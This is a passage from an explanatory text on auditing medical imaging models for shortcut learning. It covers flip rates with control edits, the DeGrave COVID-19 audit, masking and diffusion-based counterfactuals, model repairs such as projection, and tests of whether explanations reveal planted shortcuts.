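The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer where the auditor makes it. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran a classifier on pairs of images with and without a cue. They replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the image without it, one layer at a time. Suppose the logit is 3.0 with a marker and 2.0 without. Replacing the activations in an early layer might lower the logit to 2.1, undoing 90% of the marker's effect, while replacing them in a late layer might lower it only to 2.9, undoing 10%.

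In the classifiers that Wang and Lu tested, the cue's trace first spread beyond its original location. In later layers, replacing the activations at that location no longer undid much of the cue's effect. An auditor who intervened only at the marker's position in a late layer could wrongly conclude that the model ignores the marker.

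## Confirming reliance by changing the image or the model

In an intervention test, the auditor changes one cue in the image, or the model's representation of it, and compares the effect on the output with that of a control edit. This directly tests the workflow's fifth premise, that the output changes when the cue alone changes. Editing the image doesn't require the auditor to choose a layer.

### Flip rates and control edits

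Suppose a pneumonia model classifies 200 radiographs as negative, and none of them has a text marker. An auditor pastes a marker into the upper left corner of each, and the model then classifies 120 of them as positive. The flip rate is the share of negative predictions that become positive when the auditor adds the cue, here 120/200 = 60%.

The auditor then pastes a random patch of the same size into the same 200 images, and the prediction flips on 8 of them (4%). As with the black squares in occlusion, a few predictions will change whatever the patch shows. Subtracting this 4% from the marker's 60% leaves an effect of 56 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49 to 63 points. If the random patch had flipped 110 images, the marker's 120 flips would have been evidence that the model is fragile, but almost no evidence that it relies on markers.

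A random patch is a fairly weak control for a marker because it usually lacks sharp letters. If the hypothesis is that the model recognises one hospital's marker, pasting another hospital's marker into the same corner is a stricter control, because both edits add bright letters there and differ only in style.

The flip rate counts only predictions that cross the threshold. It includes an image whose logit rises from −0.1 to 0.1 but misses one whose logit rises from −6 to −0.5, although the marker affected the second image far more. The average change in the logit is therefore worth reporting as well. The reverse edit, removing the marker from images that have one, shows whether the model's positive predictions depend on it.

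By this measure, the surgical ink in Winkler and colleagues' study had a flip rate of at least 42/91 = 46%.

### An audit of COVID-19 models from start to finish

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021) applied most of the workflow to one type of model. They began with two datasets, the first of which imitated the data used for many published COVID-19 models. Its positive images came from an existing collection of 408 radiographs gathered from journal figures and websites, and its negative images from the 112,120 radiographs of the NIH collection.

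The second dataset was designed to be fairer. Its positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain, and one research team had published both collections. But the negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

A DenseNet-121 trained on the first dataset did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on the second dataset. Networks trained on the second dataset, which was Spanish, likewise did worse on the first, so the fairer design had not prevented the problem.

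The researchers then tested explanations other than shortcuts. Simpler models showed the same gap, which counts against the idea that the network was too complex. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They tried this because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and might include patients with normal-looking lungs, whereas journal figures may show unusually clear cases.

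The attribution maps were made with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the markers for the patient's left or right side, and arrows and notes that appeared only in the images from publications. They also highlighted the image's edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists don't routinely use to assess COVID-19.

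DeGrave and colleagues trained two image generators to see what else differed between the classes. One turned negative radiographs into images that resembled positive ones, and the other did the reverse. During training, each image had to return to its original form after passing through both generators, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The generators made the lungs hazier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

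The COVID-19 networks reliably assigned the generated images to the new class, so the edits together were enough to change the diagnosis. We can't tell which edit mattered, because the generators changed the lungs and the markers at once.

In the last step, the researchers isolated single features. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative radiograph and recorded the change in the log odds of COVID-19 (the logit). As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. They also tested shoulder position, because the shoulders tended to reach the top edge in positive images and sit slightly lower in negative ones.

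| Edit | Change in log odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders of a negative image moved to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

The counts in the last column are calculated from the published p-values, which equal (r + 1)/(1,000 + 1) if r random patches had a larger effect. The increase of 13.85 multiplies the odds by about a million, which would raise an image's probability from 0.001 to 0.999.

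This is direct evidence that the network relied on the markers in those images, and the control rules out a general sensitivity to pasted patches. But the p-values compare the marker with other patches in the same image, so they don't measure how many patients' diagnoses a marker would change. A flip rate over a few hundred images would have measured that.

The audit also found cues that could carry over to new hospitals, so an external test could miss them. Separate networks could recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well on external images as on internal ones. The difference in shoulder position also appeared in both datasets.

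DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible but goes a little beyond their measurements. Half of the performance disappeared on outside data, and some of the remaining half could have come from shortcuts that also work on that data, but they did not measure how much.

### Hiding the part that should matter

Exchanging markers is useful only if investigators already suspect that the network relies on them. *Mask of Truth* hides the clinically relevant region and checks whether the network can still make the diagnosis, so it requires only a definition of that region. For chest radiographs, the study used five findings and 93,203 images from PadChest, the Spanish collection that supplied DeGrave and colleagues' negative images. It trained a DenseNet-121 on each of five versions of the data: full images,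 images with the lungs hidden, images with only the lungs visible, and a version of each masked set that used a rectangle instead of the lungs' exact outline. The rectangles matter because a black area in the shape of a lung still reveals the lung's shape.

Networks trained and tested on images with a rectangle over the lungs still detected fluid around the lungs with an AUC of at least 0.85. Their lowest AUC for any finding was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the beam reached 0.72 for fluid and 0.60 for pneumonia, so those facts alone don't explain the result. A radiology resident identified only 2 of 35 findings in images with the lungs hidden, and one of those was an enlarged heart that was still visible.

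Those networks were trained on the surroundings alone, so their success shows only that the surroundings contain cues. The results for networks trained on full images are closer to a test of reliance. These networks did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible, where their AUC was near or below chance for three of the five findings.

Part of this drop may come from the masks. A pair of lungs on a black background looks unlike any training image, and a mask along the lung's edge can cut off the place where fluid collects. The networks recovered most of their performance once the visible area extended well beyond the lungs, so they may have used legitimate signs beside the lungs as well as shortcuts near the image's border.

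The results for glaucoma looked much better. The relevant region for glaucoma is the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. *Mask of Truth* used 1,345 photographs from three types of camera.

| Visible part of the photograph | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

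A second test raised doubts about this pattern. Doctors judge the disc partly by the size of its central hollow relative to the whole disc, and the size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images but not in the healthy ones, the AUC of the network that saw only discs rose to 1.0, evidently because the network responded to the size of the visible area.

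This result is the basis for the study's warning about maps that fall on the right region. But the edit changed the mask, not the disc, so it doesn't show that a network trained on whole photographs uses disc size.

Some of the study's SHAP maps were informative, such as those that highlighted a pacemaker as evidence for an enlarged heart. When the lungs were hidden, the maps highlighted areas near the image's edge, and the researchers could see no reason why. In such a case, masking can reveal that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the cue.

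### Edits made by an image generator

Removing a pacemaker from a radiograph is much harder than replacing a marker, because the editor must fill in the anatomy behind it. Weng, Pegios and colleagues remove pacemakers in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* with a diffusion model, a generator that has learned to turn noise into realistic images step by step.

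Their method adds a limited amount of noise to a real radiograph and then gradually removes it. At each step, a classifier that recognises pacemakers steers the image towards "no pacemaker", and a penalty keeps the image close to the original. In the later steps, the method also finds the region that has changed most and restores the rest from the original. The same procedure can add a pacemaker. The result, called a counterfactual, shows how the same patient's radiograph might have looked with or without the cue.

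The researchers tested this on disease classifiers whose reliance on the cue they could control through the training data. In one training set, every patient with the disease had the cue and no healthy patient did. In the next, 75% of patients with the disease and 25% of healthy patients had it. In the last, half of each group had it, so the cue carried no information about the disease. The table gives the average change in the predicted probability of disease.

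| Cue and disease | Sick patients with the cue in training | Cue removed | Cue added | Average size of change, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 100% | −0.40 | +0.26 | 0.36 |
| | 75% | −0.14 | +0.03 | 0.15 |
| | 50% | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.12 |
| Chest drain, collapsed lung | 100% | −0.04 | +0.22 | 0.13 |
| | 75% | −0.01 | +0.10 | 0.07 |
| | 50% | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.03 |
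| Ruler, malignant skin lesion | 100% | −0.15 | +0.20 | 0.19 |
| | 75% | −0.01 | +0.09 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | +0.04 | +0.03 | 0.09 |

For all three cues, the effect was larger when the link in the training data was stronger. The drain test is the experiment missing from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' study. Adding a drain had a much larger effect than removing one, possibly because the generator doesn't remove every trace of a drain.

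The last column shows why these edits also need a control. The pacemaker edit changed the output by an average of 0.12 in absolute value even when there was no reason for the classifier to use pacemakers. The increases and decreases almost cancelled out, but an auditor who looked only at the size of the changes could have mistaken them for evidence of a weak shortcut.

A more serious objection is that the edit may change more than the cue. Generators are trained on images of real patients, and patients with pacemakers often have enlarged hearts. If removing the pacemaker also makes the heart a little smaller, a sound model should lower its score. Weng and colleagues tried to prevent this by training the pacemaker classifier only on patients with the disease and by limiting the edited region. They acknowledge that the generator can still change signs of disease.

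*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, September 2025) gives an idea of how common such side effects are. RoentMod adds a disease to a radiograph in response to a short text, such as "right upper lobe mass". A radiologist and a radiology resident each read half of 800 edited images, and they judged 93% of the images to be realistic. For six of the eight diseases, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the images. The researchers dropped the other two diseases.

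But for most of the other requests, the readers also saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images. The share was 92% when the request was for fluid in the lungs (oedema), although an enlarged heart is medically plausible in that case. The readers did not assess any unedited radiographs for comparison, so the figure for realism may be too favourable.

The team used RoentMod to test whether models use one disease as a shortcut for another. They added a single finding to normal radiographs and recorded how four publicly available models' scores for all the other findings changed. Because the models' scores were not directly comparable, they converted each score to a percentile of that model's scores on the whole collection.

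All four models gave higher scores to findings that RoentMod had not been asked to add. ElixrB's scores for pneumonia and oedema rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was the least affected overall, but an added lung mass still raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 points.

Cooke and colleagues interpret this as shortcut learning, and some of it probably is. But if RoentMod accidentally draws an enlarged heart, a model that reports one is correct. The comparison also pairs real radiographs with generated ones, so any change RoentMod makes to every image counts as an effect of the added disease. ElixrB and Ark+ both tended to report oedema whichever finding RoentMod had added, which could be a shortcut or a response to a general change in the lungs' texture. Running the same radiographs through RoentMod with a request that adds no disease would help distinguish these explanations.

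An advantage of pasting a marker by hand is that subtracting the original image from the edited one shows exactly what changed. Generated edits are more useful for drains and pacemakers, but someone has to check them for unintended changes first.

### When only the outputs are available

An auditor can use all the image edits described so far on a commercial product if it accepts edited files. If the product returns only a diagnosis, the auditor can still calculate a flip rate. If it returns a score on an unknown scale, percentiles such as those in the RoentMod experiment make the changes easier to compare.

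When a model answers questions about an image, its answer may come from the question or the clinical notes, so the auditor first needs to check whether the model uses the image at all. The auditor can remove the image, or swap it for a radiograph with a different diagnosis, and leave the text unchanged. If the answer stays the same, the image probably had little influence on it. If the answer changes, the model uses something in the image, but that could still be a shortcut, and the auditor has to edit individual cues to find out.

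Such models may also give different answers to identical requests, so the auditor can send each image twice as a control. If 15 of 100 answers change on repetition and 40 change when the auditor adds a marker, the marker accounts for roughly 25 of the 40 changes.

### Removing a cue's influence from the model

Someone with access to the model's activations and weights can also weaken its response to the cue without changing the image. If the model then does better on patients for whom the cue is misleading, it was probably relying on that cue.

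In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) applied the Reveal2Revise procedure to four medical tasks. The procedure is to find a suspicious behaviour, represent the cue inside the model (for instance, by a CAV), revise the model, and test it again. In the controlled experiments, they inserted an artefact into some training images of one class. They then inserted it into every test image and measured the false positive rate, the share of patients without the disease whom the model assigned to that class.

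| Task and inserted cue | Share of the class with the cue in training | False positives without the cue | False positives with the cue | Lowest possible flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, black circle as from a microscope | 20% | 2% | 85% | 85% |
| Disease in the digestive tract, timestamp | 10% | 2% | 48% | 47% |
| Enlarged heart, brighter radiograph | 10% | 9% | 73% | 70% |
| Thickened heart muscle, noise in an electrocardiogram | 50% | 0% | 43% | 43% |

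The last column follows from the two before it. In the melanoma task, the model at first classified 98% of the patients without melanoma correctly, and its false positive rate then rose by 83 points, so at least 83/98 = 85% of those correct results must have become false positives. The first three rows are for a ResNet50. A vision transformer did even worse on the brighter radiographs, where its false positive rate rose from 12% to 97%.

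Some of these flips may come from altering the image rather than from the shortcut itself, especially with the black circle, which hides part of the skin. Even so, a timestamp on only 10% of the diseased training images was enough to cause a surprising number of false alarms.

Projection, one of the repairs, uses the CAV to remove information about the cue from the activations. Suppose the CAV is (0.6, 0.8) and an image has the activations (2, 1). Its position along the CAV is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. If images without the cue have an average position of 0.5, the repair subtracts 1.5 times the CAV, which leaves (1.1, −0.2) and moves the position to 0.5. But if the second activation also contained information about disease, the repair has removed much of that too.

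Pahde and colleagues call this collateral damage, and they observed it in their experiments. Projecting every image reduced the ResNet50's accuracy on clean images from 97% to 83% for the digestive tract and from 81% to 72% for enlarged hearts. Another version projects an image only under certain conditions, such as when the CAV indicates that the cue is present. It left accuracy on clean images unchanged and greatly improved the results on images with the cue.

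| Task | Accuracy with the cue, before repair | After selective projection |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 28% | 60% |
| Digestive tract | 60% | 92% |
| Enlarged heart | 42% | 76% |

For the electrocardiograms, the repairs reduced false alarms on recordings with the inserted noise but hardly changed the TCAV score, so an auditor who checked the repairs with TCAV alone would have missed the improvement.

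### What a successful or failed repair shows

In an April 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender compared five repairs under much less favourable conditions. Most of their training sets had only 800 images, with 8 in each of the smallest groups. One medical task was to find breast cancer in tissue samples from two hospitals, with each hospital's characteristic colour as the cue. The other was to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size as the cue. The table shows the worst-group accuracy of the same biased networks before and after each repair.

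| Repair | How it works | Tissue, strong link | Tissue, weaker link | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.2% | 42.1% | 48.1% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 23.0% | 60.5% | 70.8% |
| Group DRO | Retrains the network with more weight on groups it gets wrong | 53.9% | 75.6% | 66.7% |
| Projection | Removes the cue's direction from the activations | 62.6% | 65.3% | 66.7% |
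| Gradient penalty | Retrains the network to respond less along the cue's direction | 68.7% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| Counterfactual distillation | Adds edited images, with labels from an expert, to the training data | 45.9% | 36.2% | 66.7% |

Several methods share the same figure for follicles, probably because that test set had only about 150 images and its smallest group very few.

The two tissue columns show why a failed repair doesn't disprove that a network relies on a shortcut. In the network with the weaker link, counterfactual distillation lowered the worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while group DRO raised it to 75.6%. An auditor who had tried only counterfactual distillation might have decided that the hospital's colour was harmless.

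Delzer and Bender offer some reasons for such failures. Deep feature reweighting had little effect on many of their networks because the networks had already memorised the 32 images available for retraining. The loss was therefore close to zero before retraining began, which left almost nothing to correct. They also often had only two validation images from each of the smallest groups, so their choice of the best settings depended heavily on luck.

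Wrong cue labels can also ruin a repair. For the weaker tissue link, the researchers repeated the experiment with labels they got by clustering attribution maps, and many of these labels were wrong. Projection lowered the worst-group accuracy to 32.2% with these labels but raised it to 65.3% with correct ones, even though the network's reliance on colour was the same in both attempts.

Counterfactual distillation had the highest accuracy averaged over the groups in six of nine tests, which included faces and artificial images. This ranking calls for some caution because Bender helped develop the method. It also replaced the human expert with a second model trained on balanced data, which a hospital with a biased dataset would not have.

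A successful repair is more informative than a failed one. Suppose, for illustration, that a repair improves 40% of models that rely on the cue and 5% of models that don't. Success then multiplies the odds of reliance by 0.40/0.05 = 8, and failure multiplies them by 0.60/0.95 = 0.63. If the auditor initially put the probability of reliance at 50%, success raises it to 89%, while failure lowers it only to 39%. The same asymmetry appears whenever repairs often fail for technical reasons and rarely succeed by accident.

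The more narrowly a repair targets the suspected cue, the more strongly its success supports the diagnosis. Group DRO gives more weight to any group with poor results, so it can help for reasons unrelated to the cue, such as too few examples of a difficult kind of patient. Projection removes only one direction, so its success is more specific evidence. The auditor can repeat the projection with a random direction as a control, much as Achara and colleagues shuffled the regions in their repair. If removing the random direction helps as much, the improvement is not evidence about the cue.

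Retraining with generated images is a less specific repair. Cooke and colleagues trained a network on 65,315 real radiographs and 136,000 synthetic ones, most of them edited with RoentMod. Its scores for one disease depended much less on the presence of another. Its AUC on outside data was higher for five of the six diseases than that of a network trained only on real images from the same collection. The improvement fits their view that the models had used one disease as a shortcut for another, but the additional images could have helped in other ways. The network also tended to make the opposite mistake, underestimating a disease when another was present, because each edited image had shown only one requested finding.

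## Whether the workflow can find a shortcut nobody suspects

An intervention test can show whether a model relies on a cue, but somebody has to think of testing that cue first. In the workflow, people get the idea from attribution maps. This assumes that the person reading the maps can see the cue and name it, which is plausible for a chest drain but much less so for image contrast or traces of a patient's race, which people can hardly see even when they know what to look for.

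In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues deliberately trained models to use a shortcut, then checked whether someone who did not know about it could have discovered it. This was the same work in which they found maps highlighting a marker the model ignored.

### Three planted shortcuts

The researchers used hand radiographs, knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. The models estimated a child's bone age in five categories from the hand, graded arthritis from 0 to 4 in the knee, and recognised ten breeds of dog. To plant a shortcut, the researchers altered the training images of one class, which for the hands was children who had not yet reached puberty. Depending on the experiment, they added a tag with a hospital's initials, added a pair of vertical stripes, or blurred the background.

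The team then added each cue to images that a model had not assigned to the altered class and measured the flip rate. They counted a model as faulty if the rate was above 85% for one of the cues, and as clean if it was below 10% for all three cues and every class. They therefore knew the correct verdict on each model in advance, which is rarely the case with clinical models.

They made maps with four methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) and compared them using SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the randomisation tests. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

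| Measure | Maps it compares | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The faulty model's map of an image with the cue, and an ideal map that highlights only the cue | The map reveals the cue if the reader has an image that contains it |
| Cause for concern | The faulty and the clean model's maps of an image without the cue | The faulty model's maps look normal |
| False alarm | The faulty and the clean model's maps of an image with the cue | The clean model looks faulty |

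A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the clean model's map directly with the ideal map of the cue. These are the results for the tag in hand radiographs:

| Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | Clean model's map against the ideal map of the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
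| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Both models' maps highlighted the tag, the faulty model's only somewhat more. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient even resembled the ideal map of the tag more closely in the clean model (0.76) than in the faulty one (0.71). Some of this similarity may be an artefact of SSIM, which also increases when two maps are blank in the same places, since an ideal map of a small tag is blank almost everywhere. Even so, a reader can infer little from a highlighted tag about whether the model uses it.

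Guided backpropagation was the best at highlighting the tag in faulty models, but it was also the worst for false alarms. This fits the randomisation tests, where it traced the edges in an image almost regardless of what the model had learned.

The maps did much worse on blur. The known-signal measure was between 0.13 and 0.35 across all methods and image collections, so the maps barely highlighted the blurred region even in models that depended on it. The size of the failure is uncertain, because the paper's appendix also lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand radiographs. Even a perfect map would have highlighted the whole background, and the reader would still have had to work out that the model was responding to its sharpness.

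### What a difference between maps is worth

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the shortcut to a practitioner who inspects only images without the tag. Their results support this less directly than one might expect, because the faulty models' maps did look different from the clean models' maps for three of the four methods. The similarity for those methods was between 0.32 and 0.42 across the three image collections, which is weak or close to it on their own scale. Only guided backpropagation produced similar maps, with values of 0.64 to 0.75.

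However, this difference helps only someone who has a clean model to compare with, and that person could use the clean model instead. An auditor normally has only one model and doesn't know what its maps would look like without the shortcut.

The difference may not come from the shortcut, because two clean networks trained from different random initial weights also produce somewhat different maps. Interpreting a similarity of 0.37 requires knowing how similar the maps of two clean models are. If that figure were also about 0.4, the comparison would be no evidence that the tag changed the maps. The researchers' conclusion is therefore sound for an auditor with a single model, but it doesn't follow that the maps contain no trace of the shortcut.

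### Other explanations need the same hint

The team also tested TCAV. With the tag or the stripes as the concept, its scores distinguished the faulty models from the clean ones, and it raised fewer false alarms than the maps. It performed poorly on blur, even when the team used blur as the concept.

They then imagined an auditor who tests only clinical concepts. For the hand, these were the regions that radiologists inspect to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The scores for these concepts did not differ significantly between faulty and clean models. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but an auditor would have had no reason to be suspicious. TCAV therefore reveals a shortcut only if someone includes it among the concepts to test.

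Influence functions instead estimate how much the model's loss on one test image would change if a given training image were given more weight in training, and rank the training images by that effect. If the test image and the most influential training images all have tags, the pattern is easy to spot. But the auditor has to choose a tagged test image and notice what the results have in common.

A common quality check for these rankings would have led an auditor to trust the faulty models more. The check measures how many of the most influential images belong to the same class as the test image, on the assumption that a sound model relies on similar cases. In faulty models this share rose because the tag linked the images of its class more closely.

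### Two hundred people judge a model

The researchers then recruited 200 people to judge models that recognise dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Each participant saw the model's predictions, either alone or with one type of explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for use. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

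| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who got both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Those who got attribution maps without TCAV scores did not reject it, even when they were warned.

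The explanations had some effect even without a warning. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores rated the faulty model one point lower than the clean one, while those who saw only predictions rated both 4. With TCAV, the gap was one point with or without the warning. The warning lowered the ratings of both models, bringing the faulty one below the midpoint. It may have made people stricter as well as better at spotting the shortcut, but medians in whole points are too coarse to settle this.

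The participants were not doctors. A radiologist would notice a strange tag on a hand radiograph more readily than an amateur would notice one on a photograph of a dog, but would have no such advantage with blur or contrast. The result also agrees with Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which people who looked at maps could not tell which of two named cues mattered more.

### A classifier that reads the maps

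In a reply published the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) distinguish whether a person can find the shortcut in an explanation from whether the explanation contains any information about it. They tested the second by replacing the person with a trained classifier.

They trained 100 faulty and 100 clean models for each planted cue: a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell whether an explanation came from a faulty or a clean model. Its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models is the explainer divergence score. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

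| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The most surprising result came from images that did not contain the cue and did not belong to the class it was linked to. For the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier could still identify faulty models from their integrated gradients maps with at least 98% accuracy for each of the three cues, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that would have alerted a person. For the flat shapes, the accuracy on such images was only 59% to 69%, depending on the cue.

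They also criticise the earlier similarity measures. They built ideal maps, which highlighted the planted stripe whenever a model used it, and maps of pure noise. The cause-for-concern measure was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise, so it hardly distinguished a perfect explanation from a useless one. Their own score was 82% for the ideal maps and 51% for the noise. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity close to zero between random images, so SSIM evidently depends a lot on the set-up, and neither paper's similarity values mean much on their own.

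The reply shows that maps can contain information about a shortcut that people can't see. It doesn't provide a way to find an unknown shortcut, because the classifier learned from 70 models in which the researchers had planted the shortcut, and a hospital would need to know what the shortcut was to produce such models. The images were also simple computer-generated shapes. A classifier might do much worse on maps of radiographs, because patients differ in many more ways than the shapes do.

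### Twenty thousand words as concepts

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that many repair methods also require prior knowledge of the shortcut. One alternative is to have software propose candidate shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues tested an early method that cuts images into segments and treats recurring segments as concepts. It isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

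Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, take the candidates from a dictionary instead. Their method, visual concept ranking, is for models that take both images and text and answer in words. It can test the 20,000 most common English words, along with lists of medical terms, in four steps:

1. Score how well every word fits every image. A second model, OpenCLIP, converts both images and words into lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. If an image becomes (3, 4) and the word "tattoo" becomes (1, 0), the score is 3/5 = 0.6.
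2. Record the activations of the model under test for every image. For each word, fit a linear regression that predicts the word's scores from these activations. The regression weights, scaled to length 1, are the word's concept activation vector.
3. Calculate the directional derivative of the model's answer along that vector, and average it over the images. For skin lesions, the answer is the log-probability of the word "malignant".
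4. Repeat the procedure on resampled sets of images and test whether the average differs from zero. With 20,000 words, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0000025.

The search uses the sizes of the derivatives as well as their signs, whereas a TCAV score counts only the signs. For one layer and 328 images, the search took 60 to 90 seconds on a single graphics card, and going from 500 to 20,000 words added about 8 seconds.

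As with TCAV, almost any word would pass the significance test with enough repeats, so the ranking is more informative than the p-values.

### When the auditor's data differ from the training data

A simpler way to search a dictionary is to check which words correlate with the model's outputs. This can be badly misleading when a cue correlates with the disease differently in the auditor's images than in the training images. For example, if most pneumonia patients at the auditor's hospital have a marker on their films, a model that uses only the lungs will give higher scores to images with markers, and "marker" will look important.

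Janizek and colleagues tested this with pictures of simple shapes. In the training images, one feature always matched the correct label, while a second appeared in 10% of the positive images and 90% of the negative ones. In the audit images, the second feature appeared in 80% of the positive images and 20% of the negative ones. An audit should show that this feature lowers the model's score, because it was associated with negative labels in training.

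Visual concept ranking got the direction right in 92% of 60 trained models, compared with 18% for simple correlation. This is strong evidence that a model's gradients provide information that its outputs alone don't. One weakness is that the researchers defined a negative result as correct. The first feature was enough to predict every label, so some models may have ignored the second, in which case neither direction was right. When the training and audit images had the same correlations, simple correlation did slightly better than visual concept ranking.

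The method failed on position. In a separate experiment with eight pairs of features, its scores tracked the measured effect of a feature reasonably well for six pairs, such as red and green or square and circle (correlations above 0.6), but showed no significant positive correlation for left and right or top and bottom. Attribution maps show position well, so the two approaches complement each other.

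Someone also has to interpret the words the search returns. The researchers expected the concepts "empty" and "filled" to matter for outlined and solid shapes, but the search returned "loops" and "spots". Because they used these words in the evaluation after seeing the results, the method probably looks a little better than it would in a blind test.

### The tattoo that was surgical ink

In the main medical test, the researchers asked OpenFlamingo, an openly available model, whether a photographed skin lesion was benign or malignant. They asked either directly or after showing it 16 example images with their diagnoses, and they examined lighter and darker skin separately.

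"Tattoo" or "purpura/petechiae" (purple spots caused by bleeding under the skin) was among the words that most raised the probability of "malignant" in all of the four combinations except lighter skin with examples. Neither term made much medical sense, so the researchers looked at the images that scored highest along the two concept vectors. Both sets showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion before a biopsy.

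This led them to predict that ink would raise the probability of "malignant" on darker skin with or without examples, but on lighter skin only without examples. To test this, they drew four purple dots on artificial images of skin with no lesion and compared the model's answers with and without the dots. The results matched the prediction for all four combinations of skin tone and presence of examples.

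They did not add a control edit, such as dots of another colour, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model responds to ink in particular. The case where the dots had no effect is a partial control, because a model that reacts to any dots should have reacted there too. Winkler and colleagues' photographs of the same moles with and without real ink would be a better test.

The researchers also applied the method to 400 chest radiographs, asking the model whether each was normal. One of the top words was "wiring", and the matching images showed pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. Such devices suggest that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. To confirm the shortcut, the researchers would need radiographs of the same patients with and without the wires.

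Of the methods in this section, visual concept ranking comes closest to finding a shortcut nobody suspected. It still needs a person to look at the images linked to a word, recognise what they have in common, decide whether that is a legitimate sign of disease, and design the edit. It also needs access to gradients, which rules out most commercial products. It can find only cues that have a word and that OpenCLIP can recognise. A sensor fault in one scanner or a faint difference in contrast would probably meet neither condition.

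### Features without a dictionary

Another option is to extract the candidates from the model's own activations. The difficulty is that one activation often responds to several unrelated things, such as a drain and the edge of a rib. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It converts the activations z into a much longer list of features h, most of which are zero for any one image, and then reconstructs the activations from those features. Training minimises

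‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ |hⱼ|

where ẑ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many or large features, and λ sets how strict this penalty is. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the largest features.

For example, an autoencoder with three features might be trained on a layer with two activations. The features have the directions (1, 0) for lung haze, (0, 1) for a text marker and (0.6, 0.8) for a drain. An image's activations of (1.2, 1.6) exactly equal either 1.2 units of haze plus 1.6 of marker, or 2 units of drain. The penalty is 2.8λ for haze and marker and 2λ for the drain, so training steers the autoencoder towards the drain. The original activations could not have shown this, because two activations cannot represent three things separately.

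Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used such features to look for the drain shortcut in chest radiographs. They created an extreme training set of 576 patients who had both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 who had neither. In these data, a drain predicts the disease as well as the lung itself does, so no statistical test on the training labels could show which of the two is the shortcut.

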